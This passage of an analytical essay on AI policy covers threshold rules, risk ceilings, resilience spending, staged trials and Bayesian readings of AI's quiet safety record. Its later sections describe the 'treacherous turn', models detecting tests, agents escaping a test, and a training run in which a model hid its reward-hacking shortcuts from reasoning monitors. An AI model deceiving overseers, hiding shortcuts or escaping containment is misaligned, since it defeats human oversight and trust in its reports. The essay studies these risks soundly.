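A threshold rule does little good if the people who made it abandon it once it begins to bind. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that protects society in the worst case and that the regulator will still want to keep later.

In the model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. People find out which by using it at a larger scale (learning by doing) and by letting time pass (learning by waiting). The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society would like, either because it bears only part of the harm or because it gets more than its share of the gains. The regulator can use any mixture of taxes and bans, but it doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or how reckless the firm is.

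They propose the adjustable cap mentioned earlier, which they call an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator determines how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows. It forbids the firm from going beyond that level but lets it choose any level up to it. The regulator adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose each unit of scale is worth 1 to society if the technology is good and does 3 units of harm if it is bad, but the firm bears only 1 unit of that harm. Leaving aside the value of learning, society wants to scale up only if the chance of a bad technology is below 25%, while the firm wants to whenever it is below 50%. If the regulator thinks the chance is 30%, it holds the cap where it is. If a year of good test results lowers the chance to 15%, it raises the cap. If the firm privately discovers a problem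 that raises its own estimate to 60%, it stops below the cap, as society would want.

When a firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has a reason that society shares, so the regulator does at least as well as it would by running the technology itself. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy could do better than direct control. No policy can therefore offer a better guarantee than the cap. A tax is less reliable because a firm with enough to gain will pay it and carry on.

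The second result is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, only the adaptive speed limit both achieves the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to change it. Other policies, such as a cap combined with payments that depend on how close the firm is to the cap, can match the guarantee at the start. But after some histories the regulator would do better by changing those payments, so the firm has reason to doubt that they will last.

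This is an argument for revising a cap as evidence arrives rather than setting a single tripwire years in advance. It helps less with Anthropic's problem, because the model has only one firm and so leaves out the competitive pressure that makes unilateral promises hard to keep. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee may also be far from the best on average, since a cautious regulator could hold back a good technology for years.

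### Can a risk ceiling and a deadline both hold?

Some people want to slow AI down to make it safer. Others accept a delay only if it is too short for a rival country to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both groups what they want. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting each leading company to, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. It also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats the risk limit as a ceiling on the hazard rate and the catch-up time as a deadline of 12 months' delay.

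In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later AI model. The period covered runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed and 30 months with the permitted delay.

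Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which would mean about a 94% chance of catastrophe if that rate lasted a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times to reach it.

If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months. That is less than 30 months, so the two promises don't obviously conflict. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes twice as long, the total is 34.4 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises. They start to conflict when productivity falls below about 57% of what Gan assumes.

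| Case | Least time needed for safety research | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 months | 30 months |
| Safety research half as productive | 34.4 months | 30 months |
| Ceiling half as high | 20.1 months | 30 months |
| Permitted delay of 6 months | 17.2 months | 24 months |

Meeting a stricter ceiling takes little extra time, because making it twice as strict adds only one halving. The productivity of safety research matters much more.

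Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since a company that spends everything on safety research never builds the final model. Gan therefore also describes a workable policy, in which the company spends 12 months on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can keep to the old path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, all of it in the first two years.

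These inputs are judgements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The productivity figure is based on a judgement in the same example that strict oversight would cut the risk to 40%. Gan converts this into a rate of learning by treating the oversight as a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Others put the overall risk far lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. In the paper, the ceiling falls along with the risk, so the least time needed doesn't change. But if the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the risk at full speed were 25%, with everything else the same, the least time needed would fall to about 10.5 months.

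The calculation shows that a regulator can honestly guarantee both this ceiling and this deadline only if it can rule out that safety research is less than 57% as productive as in Gan's scenario.

### When nobody can measure the threshold

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that published thresholds differ considerably between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Confirmation may be getting harder, since METR's evaluators concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

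Anthropic's case shows how unreliable the measurement can be even with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November estimate of a doubling had a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. A threshold of twice the earlier pace is well inside that range. The result also depends on which models are included. Someone looking only at released models can argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump, whereas adding unreleased models gives an estimate of about 1.9.

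A supporter of thresholds can reply that a rule can cover unclear results. If the response applies once the top of the plausible range reaches 2, a developer has to show that it is below the line, and better measurement works in its favour. Companies followed this logic in 2025 when they added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. This approach causes more false alarms, so it suits less burdensome responses, such as better security, much more than a pause. A regulator could also choose something easier to measure, but the EU's presumption based on the amount of computation used in training shows that such a measure can stop tracking the danger.

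### When the line moves and the company is the judge

Someone setting a threshold for halting AI development in 2020 might well have chosen deceptive behaviour by a model. Laboratory tests have since found such behaviour, and development has continued. People get used to each new ability, and a company close to a threshold has an obvious motive to find fault with that threshold. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment before it declared that its research threshold had been met. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows new thresholds since the previous edition for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons.

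Some changes to a company's safety policy strengthen it. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it, and the July policy covers that danger. Freezing a poor threshold would also be a mistake, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap is supposed to change. Who can change a threshold matters more than whether it can change. Bank supervisors already use a threshold rule, the capital buffer, and a bank that runs low on capital can't rewrite it. A law on frontier AI could similarly let companies propose changes but leave the decision to a regulator, perhaps with a delay before any loosening takes effect.

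The same February review shows why outside judgement is useful. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

Outside reviewers still depend on the company for access. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review of another part of its August report, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had won the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, which is how outsiders know about the missing evidence. The terms are improving,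 but the company under review still grants them at its discretion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. A legal right of access would let evaluators see such reports in full as a matter of routine, and officials could read the sensitive parts without revealing them to competitors.

### Too little time between trigger and harm

A threshold can work as intended and still trigger too late. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard first exceeds the ceiling a little after month 13. By month 18 it is about 24 times the ceiling, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A regulator that started hiring inspectors when the hazard first exceeded the ceiling would probably miss most of the dangerous period. Cotra's reading of METR's findings also suggests that regulators could have little time to respond. She thinks a simple extrapolation of the speed-up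 leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive, and bottlenecks could slow progress.

The usual answer is to set the threshold earlier and prepare the response beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know well before a trigger who will act, and with what legal authority and resources. For example, if a model copied itself to rented computers, someone would have to detect the copy, find the provider and have the power to order a shutdown. In a pilot study, they rated 13 government abilities across various AI crises and judged that governments could not use most of them in time unless they prepared. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail. The ratings are tentative because they cover only 13 of 65 abilities and the researchers did the rating themselves.

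This answer makes the compromise less appealing, because a government that trains inspectors, passes emergency powers and rehearses a shutdown before any threshold is near spends money on a danger that may never arrive. In the example at the start of this section, preparation cost only 1 unit. If it cost 7.2 or more, the threshold rule would be no cheaper than acting now, even with a test that caught every real danger.

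## The case for measures that pay off whichever forecast is right

Preparing for a danger that never arrives is less wasteful if the work has other benefits. In the threshold example, the rule lost its advantage over acting now once preparation cost 7.2 units. If the same preparation also prevented 5 units of harm from ordinary accidents and attacks, its net cost would be 2.2 units. The rule would then cost less than acting now, even if its test missed a quarter of real dangers.

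People who favour such measures argue that a government can act without deciding whose forecast to believe. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better off whether an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary criminal or a faulty update caused the outage. Supporters would spend on resilience, which limits harm whatever its source, and on evidence, which improves later decisions.

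### Slow adoption and fast attackers

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect this "normal" technology to transform the economy, but over decades, because better methods have an effect only once companies have built products from them and people have changed how they work. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had barely affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained much from it only when they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

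Kapoor and colleagues still held this view in November 2026, but they also want to shorten the delays. AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how to make trials faster too. They have tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. That result could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

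The delay may be shorter for AI than it was for electrification. A dynamo could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent may be able to do part of the equivalent work, such as rewriting a company's software.

The argument also applies much better to jobs than to misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational change. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how quickly society builds defences.

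### Defences at the point of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive. They prefer to counter fraudulent emails with spam filters, safer browsers and staff training rather than limits on what a model may write. They would screen orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. These defences work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Licensing developers or banning open-weight models relies on a single barrier, which fails if someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one.

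A demonstration in June 2026 supports measures that pay off whichever forecast is right. University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from device to device, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). No company can withdraw such models, so much of the defence has to be on the devices under attack.

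There is also some reason to expect defenders to keep up in computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders have benefited greatly from these tools because they know their own systems better than outsiders do. The transition did cause some harm, though. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

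Biology looks worse for defenders. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a guest post on the blog Noahpinion from the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to prepare than defences. AI can supply the knowledge that attackers mostly lack, but not the factories and equipment that defenders mostly lack. If that is right, work on biological defences needs to start early, and the case for also restricting what models reveal is stronger.

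Narayanan and Kapoor call three groups of resilience policy "no regret": protecting democratic institutions and labour markets, building technical expertise in government, and direct defences such as early warning systems. A fourth group, which includes promoting open models, would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course. That readiness is a weak safeguard for open models, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

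### What resilience buys, and for how much

Electricity and water companies began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see the same pattern emerging as infrastructure operators adopt AI for core operations. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. *Load-Bearing* calls for safeguards now, before reversing course becomes too expensive, which is Collingridge's argument applied to infrastructure.

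One way to start is to define the minimum service an operator must maintain in a crisis. In 2024 PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the US president, recommended such minimum goals, along with a national observatory to find weaknesses in infrastructure. A water company might, for example, have to supply hospitals for three days with its control software switched off. It would need spare parts, hand-operated valves, and staff who have practised using them.

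Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year on early warning of disease, by adding metagenomic sequencing to existing checks on travellers, wastewater and patients. This technique reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a germ that nobody was looking for. Suppose that earlier detection would save $20 billion in a severe outbreak (an invented figure). The system would then pay for itself if the chance of such an outbreak were at least 0.4% a year. If natural outbreaks alone have a 1% chance, the expected saving is $200 million a year, and if AI doubles the chance, it is $400 million. On these assumptions, the government should buy the system whether or not AI raises the risk.

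Speed is a bigger problem than price for some programmes. Fist and colleagues also want a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software with the best available AI. But they estimate that Chinese and open-weight models are only about eight months behind the frontier, so attackers would probably have equally capable tools long before the repairs were finished. Restricting access to new models for a few months could let defenders fix the most important systems first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this might help in the short run.

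### Measuring harm

Evidence good enough to guide a decision is also worth having whichever forecast is right. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, published by the Wharton business school, Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms.

Existing counts fall well short of this because they also rise with press coverage and with the use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note, for example, that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports. Santoro (2026) warns in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that raw counts don't account for use. If incidents rise from 100 to 300 while use of AI grows sixfold, incidents per use have halved. A useful system therefore needs a common definition of an incident, figures on use, and someone other than the developer to check both.

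Two bills in Congress would add reporting from inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, as Fist and colleagues describe it, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models in internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can greatly speed up AI research. Such rules would address only some of the danger. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build from them, because half of the agents people download are designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

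Outside researchers also need legal protection, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. To measure misuse, they often have to get around a model's safeguards, but developers' terms of service commonly forbid this. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessments could overlook the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

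### Trials before release

Some harms show up only in use, as Gans argues, but a government can limit how many people are exposed while it learns about them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a product at once or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator decides from the results whether to approve the product or withdraw it.

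In their model, a trial with *x* participants produces useful information with probability

(*x*/*κ*)^*α*,

where *κ* is the number of participants that would make this certain and *α* is between 0 and 1. When *α* is low, small trials reveal a lot. If *κ* is the whole population and *α* is 0.2, a trial on 1% of people has about a 40% chance of producing information. In Gans's model, where *α* is in effect 1, the chance would be 1%.

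Suppose a product is worth 1 to each user, but if it is harmful, each user's use of it does 10 units of damage to society. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30%, so it expects immediate release to lose 2 per person. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a trial either shows whether the product is harmful or reveals nothing. A trial on 1% of people has an expected loss of 0.02 per head of population and a 40% chance of revealing the truth. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the product is safe and everyone later gains 1. The expected gain is therefore 0.28 per head, far more than the trial loses. The best trial would include about 3.6% of people. Under Gans's assumption, no trial would be worthwhile, because each extra participant would lose 2 and add only 0.7 to expected later benefits.

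Now suppose the developer can charge users the full value of 1 and believes the chance of harm is only 5%. It wants to release at once, even if it must pay for any damage, because it expects to pay only 0.5 per user. The regulator could instead charge 3 per user in advance, its own estimate of the damage. This prevents immediate release, but the developer would run the trial on 5.3% of people because it is too confident that the product will pass. To correct the charge, the regulator would need to know the developer's true beliefs, which the developer has reason to misreport. Setting the size of the trial directly avoids this problem. In this example the advance charge does nearly as well, so the model is a stronger argument against relying on liability than against charging in advance.

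Financial regulators already run similar schemes, called sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as a trial the developer undertook voluntarily.

Trials have no later benefit if nobody can reverse the release, so they suit a model kept on a company's own servers better than one whose weights it publishes. They may also miss deliberate misuse, since selected users are less likely than criminals to attempt it. Limiting the number of users also does not contain the model, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

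### Choosing a policy for several futures

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Robust decision-making is a method for finding such policies. Analysts describe many possible futures, estimate how each policy would do in each one, and look for a policy that does tolerably in nearly all of them. They often compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's loss in a given future and the smallest loss among all the policies in that future.

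The table gives invented losses for three policies in three futures, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow effects, little danger | Serious misuse | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 100 (65) | 1,000 (500) | 500 |
| Restrict frontier AI now | 30 (30) | 60 (25) | 500 (0) | 30 |
| Buy resilience and evidence | 5 (5) | 35 (0) | 900 (400) | 400 |

If only the first two futures are possible, resilience is the most robust choice, with a largest regret of 5. If loss of control is added as a third, restriction looks best. The method therefore does not remove the dispute about forecasts, because someone still has to decide which futures belong in the table. The result also depends on whether restriction works. If it only delayed a loss of control by a few months, leaving a loss of 900, resilience would be the most robust choice across all three futures.

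When analysts find a future in which a policy does badly, they usually try to fix the policy. Here the government could add a legal power to halt a dangerous model and have staff rehearse using it. That would bring the resilience policy close to a threshold rule.

### When society might not recover

Resilience includes recovering from harm, which may be impossible after a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the defences also make such a loss less likely, because an AI system trying to take over a power grid would face the same security as a criminal would. They add that organisations give a system important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this second point, because nobody had given those agents permission to act outside the test.

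They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. Such misalignment would mean an AI system causing disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. They compare this risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. But measuring an asteroid does not make it more dangerous, whereas some of the best evidence about advanced AI may come only from building it. Resilience works much better against attacks that society can survive than against catastrophic misalignment.

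### Money, attention and delay

Even "no-regret" measures use up money and attention. Fist and colleagues' proposed early-warning system and budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would together cost $164 million a year. That is little for the federal government, but their list has 23 items. One is tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would reduce American firms' sales and could provoke retaliation. One of their criteria is that a measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research proves unlikely. A sceptic could fairly apply that criterion to each item separately.

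Governments may also be bad at building resilience. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that extraordinary powers tend to grow, and that better ordinary policymaking would do more good. Yet they admit that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government isn't known for any of these, while a president can act alone to restrict a company. If much of the money for resilience would be badly spent, the losses in the bottom row of the table are too low.

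Gathering evidence can also become a way to avoid deciding. A study is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the government does. The two-stage trial deals with this by ending in approval or withdrawal. A system for tracking harm could also set a date for a decision. For example, a law could require stricter isolation of AI agents during tests if the agents were still escaping as often as before after a year of verified reports.

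## Does a quiet record count as evidence of safety?

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has caused neither mass unemployment nor a catastrophe. This record counts against a forecast only to the extent that the forecast made such calm unlikely. It can refute a prediction of catastrophe by now, yet be only weak evidence against a prediction of catastrophe decades later. People who would wait for evidence before acting tend to find the record reassuring, and those who would act first often reply that it proves nothing, but neither response is right for every forecast.

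### What low unemployment can refute

A reader might give a 30% chance to a forecast that AI will cause mass job loss starting in 2028. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the forecast is right, unemployment as low as November 2026's 4.0% is still likely, say 90%, because the losses have not begun. If the forecast is wrong, a rate that low is slightly more likely, say 95%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds on the forecast by the ratio of these two figures. The odds go from 30 to 70 to 27 to 66.5, so the reader's probability falls from 30% to about 29%.

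Now suppose the forecast was for mass job loss by the end of 2026. If it had been right, an unemployment rate of 4.0% would have been nearly impossible. If we allow a 1% chance that a gross survey error would produce that rate despite mass job loss, the reader's 30% confidence in the forecast falls to about 0.4%. That forecast was wrong, and whoever made it deserves less trust next time.

Many forecasts fall between these two because they imply something about the years before the main event. A forecaster who expects mass job loss from 2028 may also expect companies to stop hiring juniors first. Weak entry-level hiring in 2026 would then support the forecast, but only a little, because high interest rates could also weaken hiring. Strong hiring would count against it. If weak hiring has an 80% chance when the forecast is right and a 50% chance when it is wrong, a reader who gave the forecast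 a 30% chance of being right should raise that to about 41% after seeing weak hiring.

The rule applies equally to alarming data. An increase in incident reports that everybody expected is no reason for anyone to worry more.

### Four quiet years

A forecast of catastrophe usually has no fixed date, so it allows for some quiet years. Acemoglu and Lensman include a rule for this case in their model of technology adoption, where *μ* is the government's initial probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the constant hazard rate if it is. The chance of getting through *t* years without it is then *e*^(−*λt*), whereas quiet years are certain if no disaster is coming. By Bayes' rule, the government's belief after *t* quiet years is

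*μe*^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ* + *μe*^(−*λt*)).

From a starting belief of 20%, the result depends almost entirely on *λ*:

| Hazard rate if the danger is real | Average wait | Belief after 4 quiet years | Belief after 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 2 years | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 a year | 20 years | 17% | 13% |
| Zero until AI reaches a capability it does not yet have | Unknown | 20% | 20%, if AI still lacks the capability |

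Acemoglu and Lensman use a rate of 0.05 in their AI example. They summarize their assumption as "no news is good news", but at that rate a quiet record lowers belief in danger slowly. Starting from 20%, belief falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year and takes about 31 years to reach 5%. This is one reason adoption takes decades in their model.

In practice nobody knows which row applies. Suppose a government divides its 20% equally among the three. After four quiet years, its total belief in the danger should fall to about 14%. Almost none of that is belief in the fast danger, and just over half is belief in the danger that has yet to start, up from a third. A long calm is therefore a good reason to worry less overall, but a larger share of the remaining worry should be about the danger that depends on future AI.

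The hazard might also grow as AI improves. Suppose it is 0.01 in the first year and doubles every year after that. Four quiet years then lower the belief that the danger is real from 20% to about 18%. But the chance of a disaster within the next four years rises from under 3% at the start to about 16%. The government is right to be a bit more optimistic about whether the danger is real, but it should be much more concerned about the near future than it was before.

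When a record contains no events, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit on their rate without requiring a starting belief. After *t* years without a catastrophe, it excludes, at 95% confidence, rates above about 3/*t* a year. Four quiet years therefore exclude only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months, which hardly anyone predicted. At that rate, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be *e*^(−3), or about 5%. Excluding a rate of one a century would take 300 quiet years. The rule gives no reason to think the true rate is near 0.75, since the record is also fully consistent with a rate of zero.

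Harms that could arise in any conversation with a model are better counted per conversation than per year. This gives many more observations, which makes the rule of three more informative. Ten million conversations without a certain harm exclude rates above about 3 in 10 million. If people hold a billion conversations a month, that still allows up to about 300 cases a month. The estimate also applies only if future conversations resemble past ones. A new model with new abilities, or an old model with access to more systems, may need a fresh count.

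### Near misses that look like successes

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies and agencies come to accept practices that break their own safety norms because nothing terrible happens when they do. One cause is "false assurance from prior success", where people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, an inference Barkett and colleagues call "logically invalid". They see this in AI companies, where each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.

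A quiet record does not prove safety, but it is some evidence of it. A safe flight, for example, suggests that a spacecraft is safe, because an unsafe one might have crashed. The mistake is to give this evidence too much weight. NASA had completed 24 shuttle missions before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. If all the flights carried the same risk, 24 successes rule out, at 95% confidence, only loss rates above about 12% per flight.

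NASA's record also included warning signs that a list of successful flights would omit. After earlier flights, engineers had found and documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. An invented example shows how much such a finding should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a safe design has seal erosion on 5% of flights and never fails, while an unsafe design has erosion on 50% of flights, and a tenth of the flights with erosion end in disaster. An engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the design is unsafe, then sees a flight return with eroded seals. That result is nine times as likely with the unsafe design (45% compared with 5%), so the engineer's estimate should rise from 20% to about 69%. A manager who also starts at 20% but records the flight only as "no disaster" would lower the estimate to about 19%.

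People do seem to make the manager's mistake. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led, depending on the version of the story, to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but significantly differently after the failure. In further experiments, participants who had information about a near miss chose riskier options than those who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

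Expertise doesn't appear to remove the effect. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the public or people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. The pattern was similar for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, even though the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

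Luck can have this effect even when everybody knows it is luck. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* describes experiments in which participants guessed five coin tosses, then bet that they would get at least a chosen number of the next five right. The prize doubled with each step up in that number, from 25 cents for zero to $8 for five. The best bet on average is three, which pays $2 half the time, and earlier luck doesn't change that. But participants who had happened to guess well placed riskier bets.

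A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they think of it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost happened. People who see a near miss the second way are more likely to take precautions.

Much of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and people may behave differently in real emergencies. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated before Bertha, which then missed the state, but this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when Fran approached later that year. Barkett and colleagues studied real events, but they chose three thoroughly investigated disasters (*Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737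 MAX crashes), so their cases show how false assurance can develop but not how often it ends in disaster.

The Hugging Face break-in was an escape from a test, and such an escape is clearly more likely if developers' containment is poor than if it is sound. The event should therefore have raised people's estimate of the danger, however little damage it did.

This requires companies to record near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making them easy to report, protecting the people who report them, and setting a routine for turning reports into new tests and changed policies. Barkett and colleagues propose an anonymous, no-fault system like the one in aviation. They also want each more capable generation of AI to have its own evidence of safety, with earlier successes treated as "precedent rather than proof".

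### Good behaviour from a system that is weak or watched

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger that, unlike a near miss, might leave no trace until it was too late. If an intelligent AI system has goals that conflict with those of the people who built it, and it misbehaves while it is weak, they will shut it down or retrain it. It therefore does better to cooperate until it is strong enough to get its way, and then act against them. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". Similarly, a dishonest employee who hopes to be put in charge of the accounts has a reason not to steal from the petty cash.

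If a system like this never slips, it is exactly as likely to behave well as a system with harmless goals. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so even years of good behaviour are not evidence that the system is safe. They are not evidence of hidden hostility either, so someone who thought treachery unlikely beforehand should still think it unlikely.

One objection is that the argument holds only if a system deceives well from the start. AI systems improve by degrees, so a system might well start trying to deceive people before it could do so competently, and its clumsy, visible attempts would warn developers. But developers would probably respond by training the visible misbehaviour away, which could either remove its cause or leave only the misbehaviour they can't see. The warning is also useless if people treat the failed attempts as harmless curiosities.

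Another objection is that even a good deceiver would slip occasionally. If a deceptive system revealed itself in 1% of tests, 300 independent tests without a slip would lower a 20% suspicion that the system is deceptive to about 1%. If it slipped in only one test in 10,000, the same 300 tests would lower the suspicion to 19.5%. The value of a clean test record depends on how often a deceptive system would slip, which is very hard to know when some models can detect that they are being tested. Researchers can also study what happens inside a model, or compare its behaviour when detection seems likely and when it seems unlikely.

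The argument also assumes abilities that AI might not have. In their review, Uuk and colleagues found more evidence on strategic deception than on any other property. Several experiments had produced deceptive behaviour, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern that artificial prompts had set up. Their verdict on whether models are aware of themselves and their situation was slightly negative, but it depended on the scoring. Stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

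Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence about the models they examined sets no limit on what later models might do (the bottom row of the table above). They add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be one that no responsible researcher would run. For example, nobody should release a system onto the open internet to find out whether it can copy itself beyond anyone's reach. We should expect to lack strong evidence about such properties whether or not the danger is real, so that lack should reassure people very little.

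### When a measure improves and the danger grows

Sometimes the number people watch improves while the thing they care about gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to see whether a model is taking shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google studied what happens when training also puts pressure on the written reasoning, using a small training run that was not part of any production model.

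During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone counting only those words would have thought that the problem had more than halved. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

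In a comparable Google run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The result shows that this can happen without anyone intending it, though one small run can't show how common the problem is. Google could discover it only because it had a separate measure, taken from the solutions themselves.

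The likelihood rule explains why the first measure was so uninformative. A model that takes fewer shortcuts will mention them less, and so will a model that has learned to keep quiet about them. A fall in mentions is likely in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Measures often lose their value in this way once people or training methods start to aim at them. If a new law made companies pay heavily for every incident they reported, a fall in reported incidents could mean fewer incidents or fewer reports. (Bankers have met a related problem, since measured risk has been low shortly before some banking crises.)

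A regulator can reduce the problem by keeping at least one measure that companies do not train or pay staff to improve, and comparing it with the main one. If the two diverge, as they did in Google's run, the improvement on the main measure is suspect.

### Can calm data ever count against a forecast of danger?

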